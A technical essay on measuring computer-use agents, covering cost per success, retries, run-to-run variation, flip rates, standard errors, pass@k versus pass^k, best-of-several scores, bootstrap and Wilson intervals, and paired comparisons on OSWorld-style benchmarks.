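Retries can substantially raise a cheap agent's success rate. Suppose agent A has a 60% chance of success on every task and a perfect check shows whether it succeeded. With one retry after each failure, its success rate rises to 84%. Since 40% of the tasks need a second attempt, its cost rises to $0.70 per task. Agent A then beats agent B on both measures, and its cost per success is still $0.83.

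If A always succeeds on the same 60 tasks and always fails on the other 40, retries add cost but no successes, and the cost per success rises to $1.17. If there is no check and A reports every failure as a success, it never retries. Real agents fall somewhere between these cases, so the evaluator has to test the version with retries rather than calculate its score from a single run.

Retries without a reliable check often cost more than they are worth. Erol and colleagues tested majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, and self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. On questions in mathematics and other subjects, the small gains in accuracy rarely justified the cost.

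### StateAct: a ninth of the cost with the same model

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness whose main agent uses code to work directly on files and application data. It hands visual work to a sub-agent that uses the screen, and browser work to another. Before a run ends, a separate check inspects the saved result. The table compares StateAct with the reference harness in *OSWorld 2.0*. Both ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 108 tasks.

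| Average per task | Reference harness | StateAct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full completion | 20.6% | 26.9% |
| Partial score | 54.8% | 61.6% |
| Cost | $72 | $7.8 |
| Output tokens | 224,000 | 100,000 |
| Model turns | 103 | 155 |

The cost per success falls from about $351 with the reference harness to $29 with StateAct. Most of the saving must have come from input tokens. StateAct's 100,000 output tokens cost at most $7.8, its whole bill, so at the same price per token the reference harness's 224,000 cost at most $17.5. That leaves about $55 of its $72 bill, presumably for screenshots and the history it resent at every step.

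StateAct is cheaper than the reference harness even though it takes more turns. Its main agent averages 57 turns per task and calls a sub-agent about four times, at about 23 turns per call. The sub-agent calls add 98 turns, for a total of 155. Counting only the main agent would suggest that StateAct uses just over half as many turns as the reference harness, when it uses 50% more. Its caps are also separate, at 200 turns for the main agent and 50 for each sub-agent call. A run with ten sub-agent calls could therefore take up to 700 turns, while the reference harness is capped at 500.

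The harness may not explain the whole difference. The reference result used the highest reasoning effort, while Yang and colleagues describe their setting only as "adaptive thinking". The gain in full completion is about seven tasks, and on the shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified the two harnesses scored nearly the same, 78.4% and 77.3%. StateAct also used its screen sub-agent on only 28 of the 108 tasks, so its score is weak evidence of how well Claude operates a graphical interface. Still, the ninefold saving is too large for any of these points to remove entirely, and a buyer who only wants the work done would probably choose StateAct.

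### Equal spending or equal actions

Whether it is fairer to cap turns or spending depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. A cap of 100 turns per task would probably cut off more StateAct runs than reference harness runs, whereas a cap of $10 would stop most of the reference runs long before they finished.

Buyers should generally prefer comparisons at equal spending. Kapoor and colleagues warn them against substitutes for price, such as the number of parameters a model uses for each token. Mistral published a chart using this number, which made its Mixtral 8x7B model appear to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

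Model developers have good reasons to avoid setting budgets in dollars. Prices change after the test, and a large company may be able to charge less because of its size. Giving each agent the same number of actions or the same computing power allows a more lasting comparison of the models themselves. Equal action budgets also make sense when the number of interactions matters in itself, for example because each one adds delay or gives a live page more time to change.

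Researchers who test harnesses with the same model can compare them at equal spending and avoid most of these problems, since the token prices are the same. This comparison also shows whether an elaborate design does better than simple retries. If the harnesses use different helper models, the researchers should use one fixed price list and publish it.

An evaluator can compare agents at equal spending by ending each run once it has spent a set amount, or by recording the cumulative cost during each run and plotting the success rate against dollars, as with actions and minutes.

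Costs in a test can still differ from costs in use. Kapoor and colleagues examined NovelQA, a benchmark that gives a model all the questions about a novel at once. In that test, a system that looks up only the relevant passages cost half as much as a model that reads the whole book. When users ask their questions one at a time, the model has to process the book again for each question, and the lookup system costs less than a twentieth as much. Caching can make the costs of GUI tests misleading in a similar way. A hundred tasks run in one afternoon may share cached instructions, but someone who uses the agent once a day will probably pay full price for them.

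Cost can also limit what evaluators run. One pass through *PPT-Eval* (2026), a set of PowerPoint tasks, cost $54 with Claude Opus 4.5. One pass through *OSWorld 2.0* with Claude Opus 4.8 and the reference harness costs about $7,800, so five would cost about $39,000. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of their Online Mind2Web results because they expected running it to cost about $20,000. They suggest that such costs may be why published agent scores rarely come with error bars.

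## Why identical runs differ and how many to make

An agent can succeed at a task and then fail it with the same model, harness and starting state. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to rename a Chrome profile to Thomas. Yang and colleagues ran this task three times for the GUI-HARVEST study, and the new name appeared in the field every time. In one run the agent then clicked elsewhere, which saved the name, and passed. In the other two it declared the task complete while the field was still open for editing, and failed. An evaluator relying on a single run could have recorded either result.

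### What changes between runs

Some of the variation comes from how language models generate text. For each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives 60% to opening a menu and 40% to clicking a toolbar button, about four runs in ten will start with the button. Lowering the temperature makes the software pick the most likely token more often, and at temperature zero it always does.

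Even at temperature zero, rounding can make the same prompt produce different text. A server usually processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which the processor adds numbers. The processor rounds after each addition, so the order affects the last digits. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Such a difference matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but an agent may write thousands of tokens per task. Batch-invariant inference removes this effect by keeping the order of the additions the same regardless of the number of requests, but it is mainly an option for evaluators who host the model themselves.

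The screen also differs from run to run. Yang and colleagues reset a virtual machine to the same clean state twice, a minute apart, and the first screenshots differed because the clock had moved on. Notifications, a blinking cursor or changing web content can also change the screen. Loading times matter more, because a click can land before a window is ready. When Aggarwal and colleagues sped up the screenshots, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in some of its five runs and failed in others on five of the 50 OSWorld tasks, compared with two tasks at normal speed. The difference is small, but we would expect an increase if timing causes some of the variation.

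Ambiguous instructions can make results vary if the agent interprets them differently from run to run. "Make Times New Roman the default Font" can refer to the open document or to all future documents, and the OSWorld checker accepts only the second meaning. An agent that always chooses the first meaning will fail every time, which lowers its score but adds no variation.

Finally, the agent may change its plan. In one task, Astra had to clean up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. It succeeded in all five runs, sending 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. In the longest run, which took 97 seconds, it entered separate formulas for successive rows. In the shortest, which took 40 seconds, it selected the whole range and entered one formula. Changing the plan affects the success rate only when some plans are more likely to fail than others.

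### How an early difference grows

GUI-HARVEST includes a pair of runs that shared their first four steps, diverged at the fifth and ended with opposite scores. Each screenshot helps determine the next action, and each action determines what the next screenshot shows. Once two runs have clicked in different places, the model's prompt contains different images and a different history for every later decision. The runs may still return to the same state.

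Runs have more chances to diverge on longer tasks. If a run has a 3% chance at each step of taking a different path from an earlier run, the chance that it diverges at least once is 46% over 20 steps and 95% over 100. Many of these detours are harmless, as with the film titles, but some leave a dialog open or a file unsaved.

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on single interface components such as sliders and date pickers, includes a similar calculation. An agent that gets each interaction right 80% of the time will complete a workflow that depends on five of them about 33% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and the agent can't correct them.

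### What temperature zero changes

If random sampling caused most of the variation, switching it off should make agents much more consistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues tested this on OSWorld in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). They ran three open-weight models three times per task at temperature 0.7, then three times at temperature zero with batch-invariant inference.

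| Model | Average success, temperature 0.7 | Average success, temperature zero | All three runs succeed, temperature 0.7 | All three runs succeed, temperature zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 25.9% | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 29.0% | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 29.3% | 22.2% | 16.6% |

Setting the temperature to zero increased the number of tasks completed in every run by 20 for OpenCUA and 19 for UI-TARS, but reduced it by 20 for Qwen. All three changes were statistically significant.

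None of the models became fully consistent at temperature zero. A task with mixed results succeeds in one or two of its three runs, so it adds at most two thirds of a success to the average and nothing to the share of tasks that succeed every time. These two figures are 7.9 points apart for OpenCUA, so at least 12% of its tasks still had mixed results. The same calculation gives at least 13% for UI-TARS and 19% for Qwen. If the inference software worked as intended, identical prompts produced identical replies, so the differences must have started on the screen or elsewhere in the virtual machine.

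Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also had each model write a plan for the task once and follow it in every run at temperature zero. Qwen's average recovered to 31.3%, still below its score with ordinary sampling. OpenCUA barely changed, at 26.2%, and UI-TARS fell back to 26.4%.

Setting the temperature to zero therefore removes one source of variation, which is useful for debugging a harness, but one run is still not enough. It may also raise or lower the score, and it can hide how fragile a success is. If a run passes only because a window loaded quickly, and the same machine loads it quickly every time, the repeated runs will all pass even though the agent would fail on a slower computer. Some providers don't offer the choice. GPT-5's API, for example, requires a temperature of 1. The best setting for an evaluation is usually the one people will use in practice.

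### Changing the screen, the instructions and the plan

In another experiment, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed only the look of the desktop. They moved the dock, resized the cursor, replaced the icons and wallpaper, and set a different time zone. They compared three runs on the ordinary desktop with a set of three in which two used altered desktops. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all three runs on 61.2% of the tasks with the ordinary desktop and on 55.7% with the mixed set, a net loss of 20 tasks. Its average success rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5%. GPT-5 had a net loss of 10 tasks, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5 hardly changed. Ordinary screen differences, such as a clock showing a different minute, probably have a smaller effect because they are much smaller changes than moving the dock.

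Clearer instructions had a larger effect on the scores. GPT-5 read the checker code for each OSWorld task and rewrote the instruction to include any requirements it had left out. GPT-5's success rate then rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, Claude's from 70.2% to 73.1% and Kimi's from 50.8% to 55.5%. GPT-5 did better in one attempt with the clearer instructions than with the original instructions and up to five retries after failures, which reached 64.5%.

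Ambiguity may not have caused the full ten points of variation, because some of the new instructions told the agent how to satisfy a faulty checker. One task asks for the addresses of five self-service machines, but its checker passes only a document with exactly three entries. The rewritten instruction asked for three addresses, and the agent went from succeeding in none of its three runs to succeeding in all three. The researchers also had to correct 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand, because 20 made the task impossible and five gave away the answer.

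Much of the inconsistency remained with the clearer instructions. The gap between GPT-5's average and its share of tasks with three successes, which comes entirely from tasks with mixed results, narrowed from 12.2 points to 10.5. For Kimi, the gap widened from 15.1 to 17.3. Most of the improvement seems to have come from tasks that the agents had been failing consistently. Evaluators should correct unclear instructions before they finalize the test set, but they still need repeated runs afterwards.

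To test the effect of planning, the same team started from the clarified instructions and gave agents advice drawn from the agents' own earlier runs of the same task. After two rounds, GPT-5's average rose from 68.1% to 72.5%, and its share of tasks with three successes rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Kimi improved slightly. Claude got worse after the first round, then returned to roughly its starting score. Poor choice of plan apparently causes some of GPT-5's failures, although the advice may also have helped it with tasks it had never managed. An ordinary evaluation can't use this method, since the advice comes from the test tasks and from knowing which runs passed.

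### How unstable results are

The flip rate is the share of tasks that succeed in some repeated runs and fail in others. Yang and colleagues ran six models three times each on 361 OSWorld tasks, with a 15-step limit, and counted a flip when a task had both a zero and a positive score. The rate was 11.8% for OpenCUA-32B, 12.4% for GPT-5, 12.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15.6% for OpenCUA-72B, 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 20.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

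An agent can have the same pass rate in two runs even when many tasks change result, so matching totals don't show that it is repeatable. Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks, limiting it to screenshots and pixel coordinates. Its pass rate was 52.5% both times, but 48 tasks (17.3%) had different results in the two runs. For the totals to match, 24 of these must have gone from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. If each change was equally likely to go either way, the chance of an exact match was about one in nine.

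Flip rates from different numbers of runs are not directly comparable, because more runs give a task more chances to flip. If *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task, three runs all agree with probability *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³. The chance of a mixed result is therefore

$$1-p^3-(1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

The chance that two runs of a task have different outcomes is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of success on that task. Dividing a two-run flip rate by two, or a three-run rate by three, gives the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks, which doesn't depend on the number of runs. With *K* runs per task, the evaluator can estimate this average by computing *c*(*K* − *c*)/(*K*(*K* − 1)) for each task, where *c* is the number of successes, and averaging the results.

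| Agent and tasks | Runs per task | Flip rate | Average of *p*(1 − *p*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 OSWorld tasks | 5 | 4.0% | 0.008 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with Browser-Use, 278 component tasks | 2 | 2.5% | 0.013 |
| GPT-5, 361 OSWorld tasks | 3 | 12.4% | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, 361 OSWorld tasks | 3 | 20.4% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5 mini from pixels, 278 component tasks | 2 | 17.3% | 0.087 |

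GPT-5 mini has a lower flip rate than Qwen3-VL-32B but is less stable on its tasks. Over three runs, about 26% of GPT-5 mini's tasks would probably have flipped.

Astra is far steadier. It fully completed 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs and two in four runs, and it never fully completed the other six. Its score with partial credit was 87.6% in the first run and 91.6% in each of the others, so both of its occasional failures were in the first run. That could easily be a coincidence, but when failures cluster in one run, evaluators should check for a common cause, such as a slow server.

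The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when an agent always succeeds or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent has an even chance of success. Two agents can therefore both average 50% but differ greatly in stability. One may always complete the same half of the tasks, while the other has an even chance on every task.

### The error of a success rate

An evaluator who knows how unstable an agent is can calculate how far its score is likely to be off. Suppose an agent makes *K* runs of each of *n* tasks. One run of a task has an outcome of 1 or 0, with variance *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *K* independent runs divides this by *K*. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the score depends on which tasks ended up in the test. Adding the two sources and averaging over *n* independent tasks gives

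$$\text{variance of the score}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p)+\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{K}\right)$$

where Var(*p*) is the variance of the success chances across tasks and the bar means an average over tasks. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the agent's true success rate on tasks of this kind.

Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 38.6% over three runs of 361 tasks, with a flip rate of 20.4%. (Some of its scores were partial, but this calculation treats them all as 0 or 1.) The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.204/3 = 0.068. The total variance of a single outcome with a mean of 0.386 is 0.386 × 0.614 = 0.237, which leaves 0.237 − 0.068 = 0.169 for the differences between tasks. The standard error with three runs is therefore

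$$\sqrt{\frac{0.169+0.068/3}{361}}\approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 percentage points. The table shows how it changes with the number of runs. The last column leaves out the differences between tasks, for an evaluator who is interested only in these 361.

| Runs per task | Standard error for tasks of this kind | Standard error for these 361 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
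| 5 | 2.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.4 points |
| very many | 2.2 points | 0 |

Both errors are correct, and the one to use depends on the purpose of the score. The last column shows how much the score would move if the same agent repeated the same test. With three runs, the agent's true average on these tasks probably lies within about 1.6 points of the measured one. The middle column applies when the score is used to predict success on other office and desktop tasks, and the range is then about 4.5 points either way. More runs cannot reduce the error in the middle column below 2.2 points, because the 361 tasks are only a sample.

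Yang and colleagues report standard errors of 1.61 points for one run and 0.93 for three. The second figure is the first divided by the square root of three, as expected if run-to-run variation were the only source of error. Their figures should therefore be compared with the 1.4 and 0.8 in the last column. They don't explain how they calculated the standard error, and partial scores may account for the difference from those values. Using 0.93 as the uncertainty about the model's performance on new tasks would understate that uncertainty by a factor of about two and a half.

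A published score from a single run is enough to estimate the larger error, because the two parts add up to the variance of a single outcome. For a success rate *S* on *n* tasks, the error is the square root of *S*(1 − *S*)/*n*. Claude Fable 5's 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, from one run of each task, has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. In WebArena, an agent that can't handle one template will probably fail all the tasks built from it, so the real error is larger than the formula gives for *n* = 812.

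### More runs or more tasks

For a fixed total number of runs, testing more tasks once each gives a better estimate of general performance than repeating fewer tasks. Running 361 tasks three times each takes 1,083 runs and gives a standard error of 2.3 points. Using the same number of runs to test 1,083 similar tasks once each would reduce the error to 1.5 points.

Good tasks take a lot of work to write. People spent about 150 hours developing the grading rules for the 120 tasks in *PPT-Eval*, while an agent can repeat all 120 in about three and a half hours. An evaluator who already has a test set can therefore add runs much more easily than tasks, even if extra runs reduce the error on new tasks less than extra tasks would.

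More runs are the right choice when the question is about a particular set of tasks. A developer comparing two versions of a harness on the same tasks needs to reduce run-to-run variation, and so does a company whose test set contains the very jobs it wants to automate. Repeated runs are also the only way to find out whether an agent succeeds every time, which pass^k measures. To get the standard error on a fixed set down to *s*, an evaluator needs about

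$$K=\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{n\,s^2}$$

runs per task. For an agent as unstable as Qwen3-VL-32B on 361 tasks, an error of one point takes two runs per task, and half a point takes eight. With only 50 tasks, one point takes 14 runs. Astra is stable enough to need only two on its 50 tasks. When two agents with similar errors are compared, the error of the difference is about 1.4 times as large, so the comparison needs twice as many runs per agent for the same precision.

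Adding tasks is better than repeating runs when the score is meant to predict success on other tasks and the run-to-run error is already small. On the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of 108 tasks. With one run per task, the standard error for predicting success on similar tasks is about 3.9 points. A second run of every task would cost about $7,800. If the agent's results vary between runs about as much as GPT-5's did on OSWorld, the second run would lower the error only to about 3.6 points.

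A reasonable default is three runs of every task. Repeating an OSWorld test three times is often affordable. Yang and colleagues give API costs of $27 for Qwen3-VL-32B and $79 for GPT-5 for an evaluation of 361 tasks with their starting harness. If three full passes cost too much, the evaluator can run every task once and a random sample of tasks twice more, then use the sample to estimate *p*(1 − *p*) and calculate the error for the whole set. The sample has to be drawn from all the tasks, not just the failures.

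Measuring running times may take more repeats than measuring success rates. In the repeated test by Guan and colleagues, the average number of actions on successful tasks changed by at most 0.4 between runs, but the average duration changed by up to 11 seconds.

### Agents that need repeated training

Repeated runs measure how consistently one trained agent performs, but not how well the training method would work if someone used it again. Training also involves random choices, so a second training run can produce a noticeably better or worse agent.

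In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained an agent to correct particular mistakes on copies of five websites. They repeated each training run five times and tested the agents on screens from runs they had left out of training. On the copy of Fiverr, the untrained agent often kept clicking after it had placed the right order. After training, it stopped when it should on 97% of the test screens, with little difference between the five agents. On the copy of Indeed, the agent had to learn to click the filter for remote jobs. The five trained agents did so on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the screens, so a developer who had trained only one could have reported a success rate as high as 86% or as low as 0%.

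These percentages describe single decisions, on screens where another model had judged that the correction was due. They aren't success rates for whole tasks, so the spread may differ on a benchmark such as OSWorld.

Sahu and Pandey also identified the sources of variation in three of their experiments. Scoring the same agent again added almost no variation. This is unsurprising when the test consists of recorded screens, and it does not mean that repeated runs of whole tasks would agree. The training seed, the number that starts the random choices in training, accounted for at most 10% of the variance. The rest came from the selection of training data and from differences between training runs that had the same data and seed. On the hardest correction, the selection of data accounted for 48% of the variance. Repeating the training on the same data would miss this source of variation, so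 a developer should collect new training data for at least some of the repeats.

Sahu and Pandey estimate that an improvement of the size that papers in this field typically report would point in the wrong direction about a third of the time, if it came from one training run and the variation were similar to theirs. Their estimate depends on experiments with one main model and a few narrow skills, so the variation may differ in other settings.

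When training varies this much, evaluating one agent repeatedly is a poor use of money. Suppose the true success rates of agents from the same training method have a standard deviation of 5 points, and one pass through the test set adds an error of 1.4 points. Training one agent and evaluating it five times estimates the method's average success rate with a standard error of 5.0 points. Training five agents and evaluating each once reduces the standard error to 2.3 points. This takes the same number of test runs but means paying for four more training runs.

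The same problem affects software that improves a harness automatically, even though the model doesn't change. GUI-HARVEST keeps an edit to the harness only if the average score doesn't fall on either of two sets of 80 tasks and rises on at least one. With one run per task, the difference between two harnesses on 80 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points for an agent as unstable as Qwen3-VL-32B, so a useless edit can easily look like an improvement. Three runs per task reduce the standard error to 2.4 points.

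Yang and colleagues compared the final harnesses from searches that ran each task one, three or five times. The harnesses scored 43.1%, 50.9% and 49.7% respectively. The gap between three and five runs could be chance. The gap of nearly eight points between one and three is too large to be explained by random variation in the final evaluation, but each score describes a single selected harness, and repeating the search might have produced a different one. A developer who can do only one search or training run can still report the resulting agent's score, but has little evidence of what the method would produce next time.

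## Summarising repeated runs and comparing two agents

An evaluator who runs every task three times must combine the results into a score to publish. The usual choice is the success rate from the first section, here called the mean success rate. Many papers also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all *k* succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks, and both equal the mean success rate when *k* = 1.

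### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

If a task succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{mean}=\frac{c}{n},\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Each bracket is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from a group, which is zero if the group has fewer than *k* runs. The evaluator computes the estimate for each task and then averages over the tasks.

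Suppose the first two of three runs succeeded and the third failed, so *c* = 2 and *n* = 3. The mean success rate is 67%. All three possible pairs of runs contain a success, so pass@2 is 100%. Only one pair, the first and second runs, contains two successes, so pass^2 is 33%. The full set of three runs includes both a success and a failure, so pass@3 is 100% and pass^3 is 0%.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that raising the task's success rate to the power *k*, instead of counting, overestimates pass^k on average because it counts the same run more than once. In the example, this shortcut gives (2/3)² = 44% instead of 33%. For an agent with a 60% chance of success on a task, the true pass^3 is 21.6%. With three runs, the average estimate is 35% from the shortcut and 21.6% from the formula above.

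The formulas need at least *k* runs. With exactly *k* runs, each task contributes only a 0 or a 1, which makes the estimate noisy. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of text-generating models, recommends 2*k* to 4*k* runs for a stable pass@k.

### Two agents with the same average

Agent A always completes the same 60 of 100 tasks and never completes the other 40. Agent B has a 60% chance of completing each task.

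| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@3 | 60% | 93.6% |
| pass^3 | 60% | 21.6% |

The mean success rate is the chance that an agent completes a task in one attempt. Pass^k matters to someone who will give the agent the same job repeatedly, such as a monthly expense claim. That person would prefer A if the claim is among its 60 tasks. B is better on pass@k, which shows how many tasks an agent can complete if someone can identify a good attempt and discard the others.

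Real agents fall between A and B. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that Agent S3 with GPT-5 has a pass@10 of about 78% on OSWorld and a pass^10 of about 36%, so on roughly 42% of the tasks it succeeded in some of its ten runs and failed in others. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap for its agent, RoTS-32B, which has a mean success rate of 47.4% on OSWorld and an "All-Pass@4" (another name for pass^4) of 33.8%. If RoTS-32B had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^4 would be only 5%, so most of its successes must come from tasks it completes reliably.

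Whether an agent appears to have improved can also depend on the measure. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. Its mean success rate rose in all five test areas, for example from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support. The difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20. Training had apparently made the model more consistent on tasks it could already complete sometimes, but did not enable it to complete many new ones.

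### Best-of-several scores

A team can turn part of the gap between the mean and pass@k into a higher score by running each task several times and submitting the best attempt. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, had a judge model choose one of ten runs by Agent S3. With the pass@10 and pass^10 figures, there are four different scores for the same agent and model on OSWorld:

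| What counts as success | Agent S3 with GPT-5 |
| --- | --- |
| All ten runs succeed | about 36% |
| One run succeeds (mean of ten) | 62.6% |
| The run chosen by the judge succeeds | 69.9% |
| At least one of ten runs succeeds | about 78% |

A rival agent with a single-run mean of 66% would be better than Agent S3 under equal conditions but would look worse next to its best-of-ten score of 69.9%. A best-of-several score therefore doesn't belong in the same column as a single-run mean. The 69.9% is a fair score for the whole system if the judge and the cost of ten attempts are counted as part of it. The 78% would require a perfect judge, which no user can count on having.

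D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, argue that pass@k is the wrong measure for GUI agents. The measure comes from code generation, where an evaluator can test *k* programs separately and keep one that works, but a failed GUI run may result in an unwanted purchase.

They also show that a script can match an agent's pass@k without looking at the screen when a benchmark's starting states are fixed. Their replay script stores one successful sequence of clicks and keystrokes per task and repeats it. It scored 71.1% on OSWorld, compared with 70.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose runs it replays. If the environment always responds in the same way, the expected score of a script built from *k* recorded runs is exactly the original agent's pass@k. The script scored only 6.9% on DigiWorld, the team's own set of phone tasks, where the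 data, appearance and starting screen vary. Claude scored 45.7%.

These are good reasons not to use pass@k as the main score. It can still help developers, since a large gap between the mean and pass@k means better selection or more consistent behaviour could greatly improve results.

### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations. The most common error is to treat every run as independent evidence. Runs of the same task share its difficulty, so repeating an easy task mostly confirms that it is easy.

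Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with simulated results for 20 tasks with 20 runs each, where the mean was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points and an interval from about 43% to 53%. Accounting for the grouping of runs into tasks gives a standard error of 7.3 points and an interval from about 34% to 63%. More runs of the same tasks would noticeably shrink only the first interval.

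The bootstrap is a simple way to get the wider interval. From a test set of 100 tasks, a program draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each task it draws. It calculates the mean success rate of this new set, then repeats the process 10,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these means. The same procedure works for pass@k and pass^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces the business tasks in the Qwen comparison, uses the bootstrap with 20 runs per task. If several tasks come from one template, as in WebArena, the program should draw whole templates instead of individual tasks.

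Drawing only runs and keeping the tasks fixed gives a much narrower interval. In simulations that D'Oro and colleagues based on DigiWorld, such 95% intervals contained the true score only 17% of the time. Coverage rose to 56% when the program also drew the starting configurations, and to 95% when it drew the task templates as well. (An evaluator who cares only about these exact tasks can use the smaller run-to-run error from the previous section.)

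#### Few tasks, or scores near 0% or 100%

Bootstrap intervals are slightly too narrow when there are few tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, reports a simulation in which 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 91% of the time with 12 groups of related results and 92% with 15. Intervals based on the *t* distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of a small sample, did so 93% to 95% of the time. To calculate the margin on either side of the mean, the evaluator averages the runs within each task, divides the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of tasks, and multiplies by a value from a *t* table. For 15 tasks that value is 2.14, compared with the usual 1.96.

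Neither method works when every task succeeds. If an agent completes 20 out of 20 tasks, every bootstrap sample also scores 100%, and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a success rate *p* from *n* independent outcomes, its limits are

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. For 20 successes out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%. For 51 successes out of 52 it runs from 90% to 99.7%, while the usual formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives an impossible 94% to 102%.

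The Wilson interval also suits repeated runs of a single task. Three successes in three runs give a range of 44% to 100%, so they are weak evidence that the agent is reliable on that task. In the simulations by D'Oro and colleagues, the Wilson interval contained the true success rate close to 95% of the time. The usual interval contained it only 25% of the time at three runs, because it so often had zero width.

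The outcomes in the formula must be independent, so *n* can't be 60 when 20 tasks are run three times each. The evaluator can instead set *n* to 20 and count a task as a success only if all three of its runs succeeded, which gives an interval for pass^3.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose two agents each run the same 100 tasks three times. The first succeeds in 58% of its runs and the second in 52%. For each task, the evaluator subtracts the second agent's success rate from the first's. If the first succeeded in all three runs of a task and the second in one, the difference for that task is 0.67. The average of the 100 differences is 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

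Say the differences have a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error of their average is 0.40/√100 = 0.04, and the 95% interval is

$$6 \pm 1.96\times 4 \approx -2\ \text{to}\ +14\ \text{points}$$

The evaluator could also ignore that both agents faced the same tasks. If each agent's success rates have a standard deviation of 0.42 across tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(0.42²/100 + 0.42²/100) = 0.059, and the interval runs from about −6 to +18 points. This interval is wider because it counts variation in task difficulty as uncertainty, even though hard tasks lowered both agents' scores. Subtracting one agent's success rate from the other's on each task removes most of that variation.

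Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 2.2 times as many tasks to get an equally narrow interval. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a similar ratio for 40 pairs of language models on public question sets, where the calculated number of questions needed was a median of 2.15 times as large without pairing as with it.

Even the paired interval includes zero. The results are compatible with the first agent being anywhere from 2 points worse to 14 points better, so the evaluator can't conclude that it is better, and certainly can't conclude that the two are equal. The best summary is probably that the first agent is ahead by 6 points, but 100 tasks are too few to show which agent is better.

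The bootstrap also works for paired results, as long as the program keeps both agents' runs together when it draws a task. When an interval only just includes or excludes zero, the result is borderline, and the choice of method can decide whether the difference counts as significant. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) reports a difference whose bootstrap interval, from −15.8 to −0.8 points, excludes zero. Another test of the same data, which randomly reverses the sign of each task's difference, gives a *p*-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. (The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two options were equally good.)

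#### McNemar's test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use two tests for repeated runs of the same tasks. McNemar's test compares yes-or-no results, and here the question is whether a task succeeded in every run. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the first agent completes every time, and *c* the number that only the second does. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

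and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With *b* = 20 and *c* = 8 it is 144/28 = 5.1, so the difference is significant. Tasks that both agents complete every time, or that neither does, have no effect. McNemar's test therefore detects a change in full reliability, but it misses an improvement from no successes to two out of three.

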